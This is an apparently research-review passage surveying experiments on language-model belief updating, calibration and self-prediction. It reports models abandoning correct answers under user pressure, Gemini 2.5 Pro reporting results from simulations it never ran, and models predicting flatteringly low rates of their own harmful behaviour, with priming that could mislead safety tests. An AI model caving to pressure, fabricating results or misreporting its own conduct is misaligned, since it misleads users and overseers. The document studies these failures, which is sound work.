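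Models have done better when people judge their updates directly. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, had 45 people review 149 conversations in which DeepSeek-R1 tried over three rounds to persuade Llama-3.1-8B. The annotators' ratings significantly favored the view that Llama's stance changed in a reasonable direction and by a reasonable amount. But this test is easier to pass, because a reader can see that a good argument should move someone towards the claim but would struggle to notice a shift twice as large as it should be.

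### Results from biology experiments

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models on real scientific data. Each case has a biological hypothesis, such as that a certain drug increases the activity of a particular gene in one line of cancer cells. The model gives a probability that the hypothesis is true, first with no evidence and then with 1 to 16 results from other experiments, some closely related to the hypothesis and others irrelevant. Its answers can be checked against the result of the experiment that tested the hypothesis directly.

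The paper reports updates in decibans, a unit for the same log-odds scale used earlier. An update in decibans is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which the odds change. An update of 10 decibans multiplies the odds by 10, and one of 3 decibans roughly doubles them. One unit of natural log-odds is 4.34 decibans. Updates add, so the total after 16 results is the distance between the first and last credence on this scale.

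After 16 results, the average movement towards the truth ranged from +1.39 decibans for Claude Opus 5 to +4.37 for Qwen3-30B, an open model, when it answered without reasoning first. Starting from 50%, they would move to 58% and 73%. Opus 5's small movement fits with its low uptake of suggestions, even from a trustworthy source, in Shapira and colleagues' experiment.

Qwen3 moved furthest but was also the least accurate. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), was 0.33. Opus 5 scored 0.28, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. But large movement isn't bad in itself. A version of Qwen3 that Igoe and colleagues trained on such cases moved 3.65 decibans and had the best score, 0.18.

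The Brier score also depends on where a model starts. In the drug data, only about 9% of measurements show a significant effect, but the test was designed so that half its hypotheses were true. A model that started with low credences because such effects are rare would score badly for it. Igoe and colleagues therefore also measured whether individual updates were the right size, comparing only updates that began from similar credences. If an update of three decibans is the right size, the odds that the hypothesis is true should be twice as high after it as after an update of about zero. For Qwen3 without reasoning, the odds were only about 9% higher, so its updates were roughly eight times too large. The updates of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were also too large, but by less.

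Random variation accounts for some of this apparent overreaction, because each credence in this analysis was a single sample and part of each measured update was therefore noise. But the trained version with the best Brier score gives the same output every time, and its updates were still about two and a half times too large.

The models also misjudged which results mattered. In the drug data, Opus 5 gave more weight to a broad summary of a drug's effects across the genome than to specific measurements that biologists had ranked as more relevant.

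### Changes in a patient's condition

Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, used intensive-care records to ask Qwen3-8B for the risk that a patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. In about 4,500 cases, they then changed the new breathing measurements while keeping the patient's history and the model's previous estimate fixed.

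Neutral information produced no change at all. Information that repeated what the model already had changed the estimate by an average of 0.74 percentage points, and in 97% of cases not at all. Informative measurements moved it a long way:

| Strength of the new evidence | Patient worse (points) | Patient better (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle | +16.4 | −11.7 |
| Moderate | +30.9 | −18.7 |
| Strong | +45.2 | −25.6 |

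So this model doesn't revise its estimate merely because it receives more text, and it makes larger revisions when the evidence is stronger. It also responded more to bad news than to good, partly because an estimate of 30% has more room to rise than to fall. After Zeng and Zhang adjusted for this, the difference slightly reversed for subtle evidence but remained for moderate and strong evidence. The remaining difference isn't necessarily an error, since a marked deterioration may be more informative about the need for a ventilator than an equally marked improvement.

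The model updated its estimates in the right direction, and by more when the evidence was stronger, but it still predicted little better than guessing. When it ranked real patients by risk without seeing its earlier estimates, it scored 0.545, where guessing scores 0.5. Seeing its previous estimate made the new one less accurate in 46% of cases and more accurate in 30%.

### A case where the evidence swamped the prior

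*AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model proposes hypotheses about a dataset, tests them, and searches for results that change its beliefs. In an addition from February 2026, the researchers tested whether GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, could combine its prior with new evidence unaided. They measured its credence that health is a strong predictor of lifespan by repeatedly asking it whether the hypothesis was true or false. The credence fell from 0.96 to 0.51 after they showed it 25 facts that supported the hypothesis and 25 that contradicted it.

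If the two sets of facts cancel out, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the model's credence should stay at 0.96. The actual fall would be correct if the evidence were 23 times as probable when the hypothesis is false as when it is true. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the model discarded its prior and relied entirely on the text it was given.

But equal numbers of facts on each side aren't necessarily neutral. Someone who is 96% sure that health predicts lifespan expects most of the relevant facts to agree, so finding that half of them don't is a reason to become less sure. It isn't a reason if an experimenter deliberately picked 25 of each, so the right response depends on whether the model could tell that the facts were chosen this way. The share of "true" answers can also exaggerate the fall in confidence, because it measures how consistently the model answers "true" rather than how sure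 it is. The experiment also tested only one hypothesis on one model.

Their remedy is to pool the answers from before and after the evidence with equal weight. Their formula would then give about 0.74 here, still a large drop for evidence they consider neutral.

### Reconciling under- and over-reaction

Part of the conflict comes from comparing single updates with their total. Opus 5 ended up only 1.39 decibans closer to the truth after 16 results, yet its individual updates were too large. This can happen if many of the updates cancel out. A model that moves 5 decibans towards the truth on eight results and 4.8 away from it on the other eight finishes just 1.6 decibans closer. Someone who compared only its first and last answers would think it updates too little, even if each update was too large.

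Models may also vary their updates too little with the strength of the evidence. A model that moved three decibans for anything that seemed relevant would overreact threefold to a result worth one deciban and make less than a third of the correct move for a result worth ten. It would therefore appear to overreact in a test made up mostly of weak evidence and to underreact in one made up of strong evidence. The evidence in Igoe and colleagues' drug cases is mostly weak, since 88% of the results are inconclusive. Li and colleagues saw something similar with old evidence. Models of 8 to 12 billion parameters gave a summary the weight of a few dozen tosses whether it reported 8 or 64. This can't be the full explanation, because updates in the clinical results did grow with the strength of the evidence.

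The source of the prior also seems to matter. GPT-4o's belief about health and lifespan came from its training, with no supporting text in the prompt, and fifty written facts outweighed it. Zeng and Zhang instead wrote the prior into the prompt. Changing the stated earlier risk from 10% to 90%, with the same current measurements, raised the new estimate by 26 points. This fits Li and colleagues' view that models judge how firm a belief is from the text they can reread. If so, a model should give up a belief more easily when it isn't written down.

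Yuan and colleagues' forecasts fit this explanation less well, because those priors were also unwritten and the models still barely moved. The evidence in that study probably required more inference. Agarwal and colleagues labelled their facts by whether they supported or contradicted the hypothesis, so their bearing on it was fairly direct. A model that reads a headline about a delayed product launch has to work out what the delay implies for the forecast, and the film-rating task showed that models can fail at this step even when they have understood the evidence.

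Model size explains less than the coin-toss results suggest. In those tests, by Samanta and colleagues, small models updated too little and large ones too much, which would fit how little the small forecasting models moved. But Qwen3-8B, also a small model, changed its estimates of patients' risk by up to 45 points, and Opus 5, one of the most capable models in any of these studies, moved the least on the biology results.

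## Whether updates follow the probabilities models themselves state

The experiments with coins, news and biology compared models with an outside standard. Another test is whether a model's updates fit the probabilities it states itself. If a model states how probable a claim is, and how probable a piece of evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false, Bayes' rule determines the probability it should give the claim after seeing that evidence. A model can pass this test even if the probabilities it states are wrong about the world.

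### Diagnoses implied by a model's own numbers

Pal and colleagues ran the test on seven chat models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 767 patient records from a diabetes dataset. They randomly split each patient's measurements, such as age, blood glucose and number of pregnancies, into two groups. They showed the model the first group and asked it to answer "T" if the patient would count as diabetic and "F" if not. They calculated the prior from the relative probabilities of those two tokens. In the next turn, they revealed the remaining measurements and calculated the posterior the same way.

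They also obtained the model's estimates of two likelihoods: the probability of the new measurements if the patient has diabetes (a) and if the patient does not (b), in both cases given the measurements already seen. With a prior of p, these imply a posterior of

p* = a × p / [a × p + b × (1 − p)]

Suppose a model assigns diabetes a prior probability of 0.30, and assigns the new measurements a probability of 0.20 with diabetes and 0.05 without it. The implied posterior is 0.060/(0.060 + 0.035), or 0.63. If the model's actual posterior is 0.90, the gap is 0.27 and the squared gap is 0.07. In log-odds, the model moved by 3.04, while its likelihoods implied a move of 1.39.

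The average squared gap was 0.06 for Llama, the most consistent model, and about 0.25 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the least consistent. The other models fell between 0.11 and 0.25. Pal and colleagues also report an average difference of "up to 30%" between the two posteriors. That figure is not squared, and a gap of 0.30 corresponds to a squared gap of 0.09. The average gap must lie between the average squared gap and its square root. That range is 0.25 to 0.50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is consistent with the 30% figure, and 0.06 to 0.24 for Llama.

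The average gap equals the square root of the average squared gap only if every patient's gap is the same size. Here the average squared gap is 0.25, so its square root is 0.50, but the average gap is only 0.30. The gaps must therefore be very unequal. For example, 64% of patients could have no gap and the other 36% a gap of 83 percentage points.

Gaps that large may arise partly because the prompt asked for a classification, so a model with 70% confidence in a diabetes diagnosis could reasonably put nearly all its probability on "T". The likelihoods are also hard to estimate, since few doctors could say how probable an exact combination of insulin level, blood pressure and age is among diabetic patients. If a model's likelihoods are poor, the error may be in the implied posterior rather than the direct answer. But in every model except GPT-4o, the implied posterior predicted the real diagnoses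 better than the direct answer did. Even the prior predicted them better than the direct answer. So the likelihoods contained useful information, and most models became less accurate when they were given more of the patient's record.

### Better coherence in larger pretrained models

In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) reached a more favorable conclusion. They studied base models from five families, with up to about 14 billion parameters. In their example, the text "My favourite author is" can continue with any of five writers' names, and the evidence is a statement such as "I prefer reading character-driven narratives." For each pair of writers, the model's likelihoods imply how far the evidence should shift the log-odds between them. The researchers compared this predicted shift with the actual one in 6,460 such cases.

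Their measure, the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, is the correlation between implied and actual shifts. Sobotka and colleagues later used it for strategic games. The coefficient ranged from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.74 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. It rose with model size within each family, except between one pair of GPT-2 models.

The models did much worse on the size of their updates. The line relating Qwen's actual shifts to the implied ones had a slope of 0.48, so Qwen typically moved less than half as far as its own likelihoods implied. Every other model also moved too little. Imran and colleagues suspect this has to do with the evidence sentences, to which the models assigned much lower probabilities than to the short names.

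In an earlier version of the work, Imran and colleagues had used the average squared error between implied and actual shifts, and had concluded that larger models were *less* coherent. An invented case shows how the two measures can disagree:

| Model | Implied shifts (log-odds) | Actual shifts | Correlation | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, −2, 4 | 1, −1, 2 | 1 | 2.00 |
| B | 0.2, −0.2, 0.4 | −0.2, 0.2, −0.4 | −1 | 0.32 |

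Model B always updates in the wrong direction but has the smaller error, because it hardly distinguishes between the hypotheses. A model that gave every token the same probability would have no error. Larger models make sharper distinctions, which can increase their measured error. The correlation doesn't depend on the size of the updates, so Model A gets a perfect score.

Pal and Imran, with their colleagues, both calculated the correct update from the model's own likelihoods and measured credences using token probabilities. But Pal and colleagues tested chat assistants, elicited the prior and posterior in one conversation, and penalized any difference between the model's posterior and the calculated one. Imran and colleagues tested base models, elicited each probability in a separate conversation, and scored only how well the model's shifts tracked the calculated ones. A model could therefore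 do well on Imran's test and badly on Pal's.

The under-reaction that Imran and colleagues found probably can't explain Pal's results by itself. Starting from a credence of 0.50, a model that moves 48% of the implied distance in log-odds ends up at most about 16 percentage points from the implied posterior, a squared gap of 0.025. Pal's squared gaps were at least twice that, so either the priors were often extreme or the chat models made other errors. The benefit of size also doesn't clearly extend to chat models, since the most consistent model in the diabetes test was the smallest.

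### What changes when models can reason

Pal's models had to give a diagnosis in one letter, without reasoning first. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested newer open models with and without written reasoning in games of Twenty Questions about animals. As a game went on, the model rated how well each animal on its list fitted the answers so far. The researchers compared these ratings with a posterior computed from the probabilities the model gave to each answer for each animal. If a model rates a "yes" to "Does it swim?" as three times as likely for an otter as for a cat, a "yes" should triple the odds of otter against cat.

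Without reasoning, all five models drifted far from the posteriors implied by their own stated probabilities after a few answers. By the end, they gave the right animal a probability at least 30 percentage points lower, on average, than an agent that followed Bayes' rule and chose its own questions. Reasoning helped all three models that supported it, and with it Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten answers.

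Reasoning also helped in an invented world of proteins and laboratory tests, where the researchers supplied every probability and the reasoning models calculated the posteriors almost exactly. In a harder version that required a simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the right method. When it couldn't run code, it reported results from simulations it had never run. With access to Python, it wrote and ran the simulation and came close to the correct answer.

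These results make it unsafe to apply Pal's figures to current models that reason before answering. They also suggest that coherence depends on whether the model treats the task as a calculation. The prompts in these games encouraged calculation by asking for probabilities over a list of options, unlike a user's casual mention of a new symptom.

### Bets and other actions

A model's stated probabilities should also predict what it does. Pal and colleagues asked their models for probabilities on 366 open Metaculus questions, then showed them the crowd's probability as a market price and told them to bet from a capital of $100. The goal was to maximize either expected money or the expected logarithm of money. For the first goal, the best choice is to bet everything on the side the model considers underpriced. For the second, the Kelly criterion gives the share of capital to bet on "yes":

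share = (p − m)/(1 − m)

where p is the model's credence in "yes" and m is the lower market price. With a credence of 0.35 and a price of 0.25, the right bet is $13.30.

Models chose the side favored by their own stated or token probabilities at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often chose the other side in most of their bets. The amounts they bet were also poor. When the goal was logarithmic, most models would have come closer to the best bets under their own probabilities by never betting. Six of the seven models always picked the right side in a trial with a fair coin at unfair odds, so they generally understood the task.

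The market price is itself evidence, so a model should move its estimate towards the price before betting. This could explain bets that are too small, but not bets on the opposite side, because a model that starts above the price and moves part of the way towards it is still above it. Random variation in a model's answers doesn't explain the pattern well either, because the directions of each model's bets under the two goals correlated at roughly 0.85 to 0.90. The bets seem to reflect a fairly stable view that the earlier probabilities did not capture.

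Newer models seem to act more consistently with the beliefs they express. In the most capable models that Smolin and Wilder tested, stated probabilities predicted bets and decisions well. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026), five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose batches of experiments to search for the best molecule, protein or reaction. A separate model estimated from their reasoning how likely they thought each ingredient was to belong to the best candidate. These estimates had a correlation of 0.76 with the beliefs implied by the experiments the models chose.

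The models' stated intentions were less informative. The models mentioned exploring new options in 92% of cases, but without statistical tools, the strength of that intention was unrelated to how much their chosen experiments differed from earlier ones. Akke and colleagues attribute this to poor ability rather than insincerity, because the models did try to explore but kept choosing close variants of experiments already in the prompt. Explicitly telling them to explore made no difference.

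Whether a model acts on its stated beliefs is a separate question from whether those beliefs are coherent. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) notes that a decision maker can really hold beliefs that don't form a consistent set of probabilities. A model could therefore fail the diabetes test and still bet exactly in line with its stated probabilities.

### Whether models defend their confident answers more

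If a user says an answer is wrong without giving a reason, a model should be more willing to give up a guess than an answer it is sure of. *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* states this as the norm that a model should not, on average, defer more often when its confidence is high than when it is low. The norm applies no matter how deferential the model is overall.

Pal and colleagues tested this with questions about code, general facts, graduate-level science and school mathematics. They recorded the model's confidence in its answer, challenged it with a message such as "Your answer to the initial question is incorrect", and noted whether it kept the answer. They then sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and calculated the rank correlation between a group's confidence and the share of its answers that the model kept. A correlation of 1 means the model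 kept a larger share of answers in each more confident group, and −1 means the reverse. The table gives the correlation averaged over the four subjects, with confidence measured by token probabilities.

| Model | Score | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 | 69% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 0.84 | 77% | 60% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.76 | 51% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.56 | 66% | 52% |
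| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.44 | 61% | 27% |
| Mistral Small | 0.42 | 56% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 50% | 33% |

Most models followed the norm to some extent, but not in every subject. On general facts, Llama scored −0.89, meaning it was more likely to abandon answers it was more confident in. This result depends on how confidence is measured, since Llama scored 0.64 on the same subject when the researchers measured its confidence by sampling 100 answers.

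A model can score high without changing its answers at the right times. GPT-4o mini had the best score but kept wrong answers almost as often as right ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored half as high but was far better at giving up wrong answers while keeping right ones. Perhaps Gemini worked out the answer again after the challenge, as Lee's models sometimes did, or its token probabilities were a poor guide to whether its answers were right. The score also doesn't measure how much confidence affects whether a model keeps its answer, so a model that kept 50% of its least confident answers and 52% of its most confident ones could still score 1.

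The researchers then told the three open models in their instructions to follow the norm, by holding on to beliefs they were sure of and being more willing to change the others. When they measured confidence by sampling, Llama's score rose from 0.59 to 0.75 and Gemma's from 0.58 to 0.80, while Mistral's fell slightly, from 0.69 to 0.66. When they used token probabilities instead, none of the three improved by more than 0.10.

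The norm itself probably did not cause these gains. Telling the models to add a percentage confidence to their answers, with no advice about when to change them, raised the three sampling scores to 0.77, 0.83 and 0.82. Telling them to answer briefly raised Gemma's score to 0.82. Most of Gemma's improvement came from the science questions, where all three instructions raised its score from 0.12 to above 0.90. On those questions, changing the instructions at all seems to have mattered more than their content.

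Pal and colleagues also changed the models' internal activations directly. They took the average difference in activations between cases where a model kept its answer and cases where it switched, then added a multiple of that difference to the activations as the model responded. On the science questions, this raised Mistral's token-probability score from −0.47 to 0.46 and Llama's from 0.22 to 0.56.

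### Whether a model's next update is predictable

A coherent agent's expected future credence must also equal its current one, a condition statisticians call the martingale property. In the supplement example, the model has a 25% chance of falling to 0.40 and a 75% chance of rising to 0.80, for an average of 0.70, which is its prior. If it expected its credence to average 0.75 after the study, its credence should already be 0.75.

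The property concerns the average change in confidence, not which direction is more likely. A coherent agent can therefore think it will probably become a little more confident, as long as a less likely but larger drop balances the gain. Here a rise is three times as likely as a fall, but the fall would be three times as large.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the property into a test that needs no correct answers. They fitted a line to many questions,

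change in belief = M × prior + constant

and used the slope M as the score. For a coherent agent, M should be zero. If M is positive, the model tends to raise its high credences and lower its low ones, or at least to raise the high ones by more. The researchers call this belief entrenchment. If M is negative, beliefs tend to fall back from wherever they started.

They applied the test to the written reasoning of six models, using GPT-4o as a judge to read off the model's belief at each step. The questions included forecasts from Metaculus and Polymarket and opinions from ChangeMyView. Without special instructions, the scores per reasoning step were:

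| Model | Forecasting | ChangeMyView |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | 0.067 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.021 | 0.050 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.034 | 0.116 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076 | 0.121 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035 | 0.142 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018 | 0.104 |

Every score except GPT-4o's on forecasting differed significantly from zero. Averaged over models and instructions, the score was 0.037 for forecasts and 0.103 for the value questions. At 0.103, an opinion that starts at 0.9 gains about 0.08 more per step than one that starts at 0.1, and the effect can build up over several steps. In forecasting, higher scores went with less accurate predictions. When two copies of a model debated a forecast from opposite sides, none of the scores differed significantly from zero.

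Asking models to be open-minded had little overall effect. The average score across all settings was 0.072 when they were told to think critically, 0.075 when they were given no instructions, and 0.082 when they were told to stick to their prior view. Telling them to think critically did help with forecasts, but not with value questions.

Some of this entrenchment may reflect changes in wording rather than belief. Reasoning often begins with cautious language and ends with a firm conclusion. If the judge scores a tentative opening as 0.6 and a plain conclusion as 0.8, it will record a predictable rise even if the model's credence was 0.8 throughout. The property is also harder to apply to value questions, where it is less clear what a probability of 0.8 refers to. The models received no new outside evidence, so the study tests how their beliefs change during reasoning, not how they respond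 to such evidence.

When new data did arrive, Akke and colleagues found the opposite. They first had to correct the score for noise, which can make a perfectly coherent agent appear to overreact. If a reading of the prior is too high by chance, the change from that reading to the posterior will be too low by the same amount, which pushes the slope below zero. For a coherent agent with independent errors in the readings, the expected slope is

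−(variance of the errors)/(variance of the true priors + variance of the errors)

If the true priors have a standard deviation of 0.20 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.10, the slope will be −0.20 even if there is no real overreaction. The same bias would make He's positive scores too low, so this kind of noise can't explain the entrenchment.

After the correction, the scores in Akke's chemistry and biology experiments were still negative. The models' beliefs followed the latest results too closely, whether the prompt gave the real chemical names, generic labels or no information about the subject. The first batch of results moved their beliefs about three times as much as later ones. This fits the earlier finding that text in the prompt can outweigh a belief based only on training. Apparently, models can hold a view too firmly while reasoning about it but still revise it too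 much when they receive new data.

A model's own answers can change its beliefs. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) had models answer the same question repeatedly with their earlier answers in view. A coherent agent's probabilities shouldn't drift in a predictable direction under these conditions, because its own answers give it no new information on average. The models' probabilities drifted at first but settled after enough repetitions, and further training reduced the drift. In Pal's diabetes test, the model gave its posterior after already giving one answer, so part of the change might have occurred without any new measurements.

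### Conditional forecasts and what happens afterwards

Before these studies, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) had checked whether models' forecasts, including conditional ones, were consistent with each other. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, they asked models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet sets of related questions about future events. One check requires the probability of P to equal the average of its probabilities given Q and given not-Q, weighted by how likely Q and not-Q are, as in the supplement example. Another requires the probability that P and Q both happen to equal the probability of P multiplied by the probability of Q given P. The researchers measured each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's forecasts.

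More consistent models generally forecast more accurately, and the correlation was above 0.9 for some checks, including those on conditional probabilities. But adjusting a model's forecasts to satisfy particular checks did not make them more accurate or more consistent on other checks. Matta, Naphade and Zou found in *Rethinking LLM Confidence* that widely used confidence estimates broke the rules of probability even when they appeared well calibrated.

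These checks compare a conditional forecast with other forecasts made before anyone knows the outcome, so they don't show what the model will believe once it learns that Q has happened. *Contingent Belief Updating* (Aina, Amelio and Brütt, 2024) compared people's conditional judgments with judgments made after seeing the evidence. Participants judged which of two equally likely bags a colored ball came from, knowing how many balls of each color each bag held. If blue balls are three times as common in bag A as in bag B, a blue ball should raise the probability of bag A to 0.75. Some participants saw the ball before answering, some imagined one color, and others gave an answer for each possible color.

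People who imagined a single color treated the ball as less informative than people who had seen it did, and their answers were over 50% further from the correct ones. For those who considered both colors, errors were about a third larger than for people who had seen the ball. Comparing the two colors removed the extra error when they were equally informative, but didn't help when they weren't. Most of the academic economists surveyed had expected thinking ahead to leave errors unchanged or reduce them. Together with Zhao and colleagues' earlier experiments, this suggests that people's conditional forecasts understate how much their beliefs will change.

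Whether models do the same is unknown. No published experiment appears to have asked a model what probability it would give a claim if it learned a certain fact, supplied that fact in a separate session, and compared the two probabilities. Pal's and Imran's tests come close, since a prior and two likelihoods imply a conditional forecast, but a model asked directly for that forecast might give a different number.

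Such an experiment would need to allow for inconsistency between sessions. Filbry and colleagues asked models for probabilities of related events, such as a film scoring at least 95% on a review site, and checked whether the answers followed basic rules of probability, such as that an event can't be more probable than a broader one that includes it. When each question came in a separate conversation, the answers broke the rules in more than half of the scenarios for almost every model and rule. When the questions came in one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma-4-31B. A model's forecast in one session could therefore differ from its credence in another even if it updated exactly as it had said it would.

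## Whether models can predict that they will give way under disagreement

Researchers have tested self-forecasts more directly than conditional forecasts, by asking models how often they would drop a correct answer if a user disagreed and then counting how often they did. Blandfort and Pawar did this on a large scale as one of nine behavioural evaluations. The others included tests of demographic bias, lying under pressure, cheating on graded exams, and breaking company policy for an insistent customer. They tested six small and mid-sized models and three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). They counted each frontier model twice, once with written reasoning and once without, for a total of twelve entries.

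### A forecast for each subject

The sycophancy evaluation uses MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. A model answers 20 questions in each subject, and after each answer the user insists that a different option is correct. The measured rate for each subject is the share of the model's correct answers that it then abandons. In separate sessions, the model receives a description of this situation for each subject and predicts in how many of 100 such cases it would change its answer.

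The main score is the correlation across subjects between a model's forecasts and its measured rates of giving way. It shows whether the model can predict which subjects it is more likely to give way on, but not whether its forecasts are too high or too low. A model that gives the same forecast for every subject scores zero, even if that forecast matches its average rate.

Llama-3.3-70B forecast 0% for every subject, so it scores zero. When Blandfort and Pawar showed Llama the exact questions and asked for a forecast on each one, its forecasts varied and had a correlation of 0.20 with its measured rates of caving. The other models' average rate of caving in each subject was a better predictor of Llama's rates, with a correlation of 0.37.

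Llama might have been able to predict how often it would cave but withheld the answer. To test this, the researchers reworded the question in several styles, including slang with a reassurance that models cave all the time. Llama still answered 0% or gave nearly the same higher number for every subject. With the smaller models, the researchers also tried a method used in surveys on embarrassing topics. The model gives only the number of behaviours on a list that it would show, and the researchers estimate the rate by comparing the counts for lists with and without caving. This method produced no useful forecasts either.

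A simpler possible reason for answering 0% is that the description states that the model's first answer was correct, which the model can't be sure of when a real user objects. Someone who knows they are right has no reason to give way, so never giving way is sensible in the case described, but 0% is a poor prediction of how often the model gives way to real users.

### The generic-subject control

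A model could forecast its own behaviour accurately without any knowledge specific to itself, by describing how AI assistants usually behave. Blandfort and Pawar therefore asked each question again about "capable AI agents in general", as a generic-subject control. If a model's forecasts draw on knowledge of itself, they should get worse when the question is no longer about that model. The table gives average correlations between the forecasts and the behaviour of the model being predicted.

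| Basis of the forecast | Sycophancy | All nine evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Description only, asked about itself | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Description only, asked about AI in general | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Exact questions shown, asked about itself | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Exact questions shown, asked about AI in general | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Exact questions shown, average of other models' answers about themselves | 0.43 | 0.35 |
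| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.67 | 0.53 |

Showing models the exact questions made their forecasts much better, but asking each model about itself did not. With the questions shown, the generic version did at least as well across the nine evaluations, and the 95% confidence interval for the advantage of asking a model about itself ran from −0.10 to +0.03. Each model's forecasts correlated almost as strongly with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with its own (0.27).

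A model's past record was also no more useful to that model than to another one. When models saw their own measured rates in some subjects and predicted their rates in the rest, their forecasts of caving correlated with their behaviour at 0.38. Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts from the same records correlated at 0.37.

Other models' behaviour probably predicts caving so well because models find the same subjects hard. In the evaluation of plain accuracy, only about 4% of the reliable variation between subjects was specific to one model. Yao and colleagues showed that a model changes an answer more easily when it is less confident in it, so most models should cave more in the subjects where most models are unsure. A model can forecast this without self-knowledge if it has some knowledge of which exam questions are difficult.

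### The flattering bias

Models gave different forecasts for themselves than for AI in general. From a description alone, they put their own rate of giving way 8 percentage points too low on average, while their forecasts for AI in general were 5 points above their own measured rates. With the exact questions shown, their forecasts were 9 points too low for themselves and 1 point too low for AI in general. Across the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behaviour, asking about the model itself rather than AI in general lowered the forecast by 15 points from a description and by 9 with the exact material shown. On the accuracy test, where a high rate is good, it raised the forecast. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the final results, so it is weaker evidence than the tests they had planned.

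The bias seems to arise partly because models treat a request to predict their own behavior as a question about how they should behave. In a follow-up with the six smaller models, 72% of the answers about "you" were exactly 0, compared with 49% of the answers about AI in general. In some explanations, a model wrote that it would not do such a thing and answered 0 for itself, but predicted a high rate for a typical assistant facing the same question, reasoning that assistants give a lot of weight to a confident user.

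An assistant's prediction that it would not give in to pressure is poor evidence of how often it does. When asked what a typical assistant would do, it gives a less flattering answer, which predicts its own behaviour at least as well as its answer about itself.

### Possible signs of self-knowledge

A model's forecasts could be mostly generic and still contain a little information specific to that model. To test this, Blandfort and Pawar removed whatever the other models' behaviour could predict from both the forecasts and the measured rates, then correlated what was left. Forecasts made from a description alone showed no clear remaining correlation. When models saw the exact questions, the remaining correlation on sycophancy was 0.21 (confidence interval 0.06 to 0.35).

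If that correlation reflects self-knowledge, it accounts for about 4% of the remaining variation. But it could also arise if a model's forecasts responded to some feature of the questions that other models' behaviour didn't reflect. The researchers also hadn't specified the sycophancy claim in advance. In a second test, they checked whether a model's forecast for itself differed from its forecast for AI in general in the same direction as its behaviour differed from other models' behaviour. With one wording, the correlation on sycophancy was 0.22, but the average across the evaluations was close to zero with every wording.

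Some models rated themselves firmest in the subjects where they caved most. Such ratings are still informative once reversed. The researchers used some subjects to work out whether a model's ratings needed reversing, then applied the result to other subjects. This raised the correlation from 0.23 to 0.35 when models saw pairs of questions and said on which one they would be more likely to cave, but it did not improve direct forecasts of how often they would cave. It also requires first measuring the model's behaviour in some subjects, which asking the model was meant to make unnecessary.

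The study did not detect any advantage for the frontier models in predicting their own behaviour. On four text-only evaluations, including sycophancy, when models forecast their behaviour from a description, the correlation between forecast and behaviour was only 0.02 higher for frontier models than for smaller ones. When models saw the exact questions, the average correlations were 0.36 for frontier models and 0.32 for smaller ones. For two of the three frontier models, written reasoning improved the forecasts made after seeing the questions, but it improved their answers about AI in general at least as much. These models seem to understand AI assistants better without understanding themselves any better. The study can't exclude a modest gain, since the interval for the 0.02 difference runs from −0.12 to +0.17, and it used only low-effort reasoning.

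### Stated intentions and later behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar collected forecasts and behaviour in separate sessions. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, compared separate sessions with a single shared one, using eleven models. They adapted a type of psychology questionnaire that asks whether someone intends to do a specific thing in a specific situation. The sycophancy questionnaire had two versions, in which the model rated its agreement with statements about either relying on independent judgment or deferring when uncertain. The model also answered moral dilemmas, read a conflicting opinion after each answer, and answered again. Moral dilemmas have no answer key, so a changed answer isn't necessarily caving.

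The researchers tested each model under 27 combinations of randomness settings and standing instructions, with both versions of the questionnaire. For each model, they then correlated its stated intention to follow a policy with how closely it followed that policy. The average correlation was 0.47 when the questionnaire and the dilemmas came in the same conversation, which is as strong as the link between people's intentions and actions in a well-known review of human studies. With separate conversations, the average fell to −0.07, indistinguishable from zero.

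What a model says about itself may correlate with what it does later in the same conversation for two reasons. The model may have a stable disposition that shapes both, or the earlier text may prime the behaviour, so that a model that has just endorsed independent judgment goes on to act independently. Only a stable disposition should produce the correlation when the self-description and the behaviour come from separate conversations.

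The sycophancy results fit priming. Models' questionnaire answers were fairly consistent between the two set-ups (correlation 0.59), but their behaviour was not (−0.02). After the questionnaire about independent judgment, models almost never changed their answers to the dilemmas. Without a questionnaire in the conversation, several of the same models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, changed 75% to 100% of their answers. These models would have appeared very resistant to sycophancy in a safety test that included questions about it and measured it in the same conversation.

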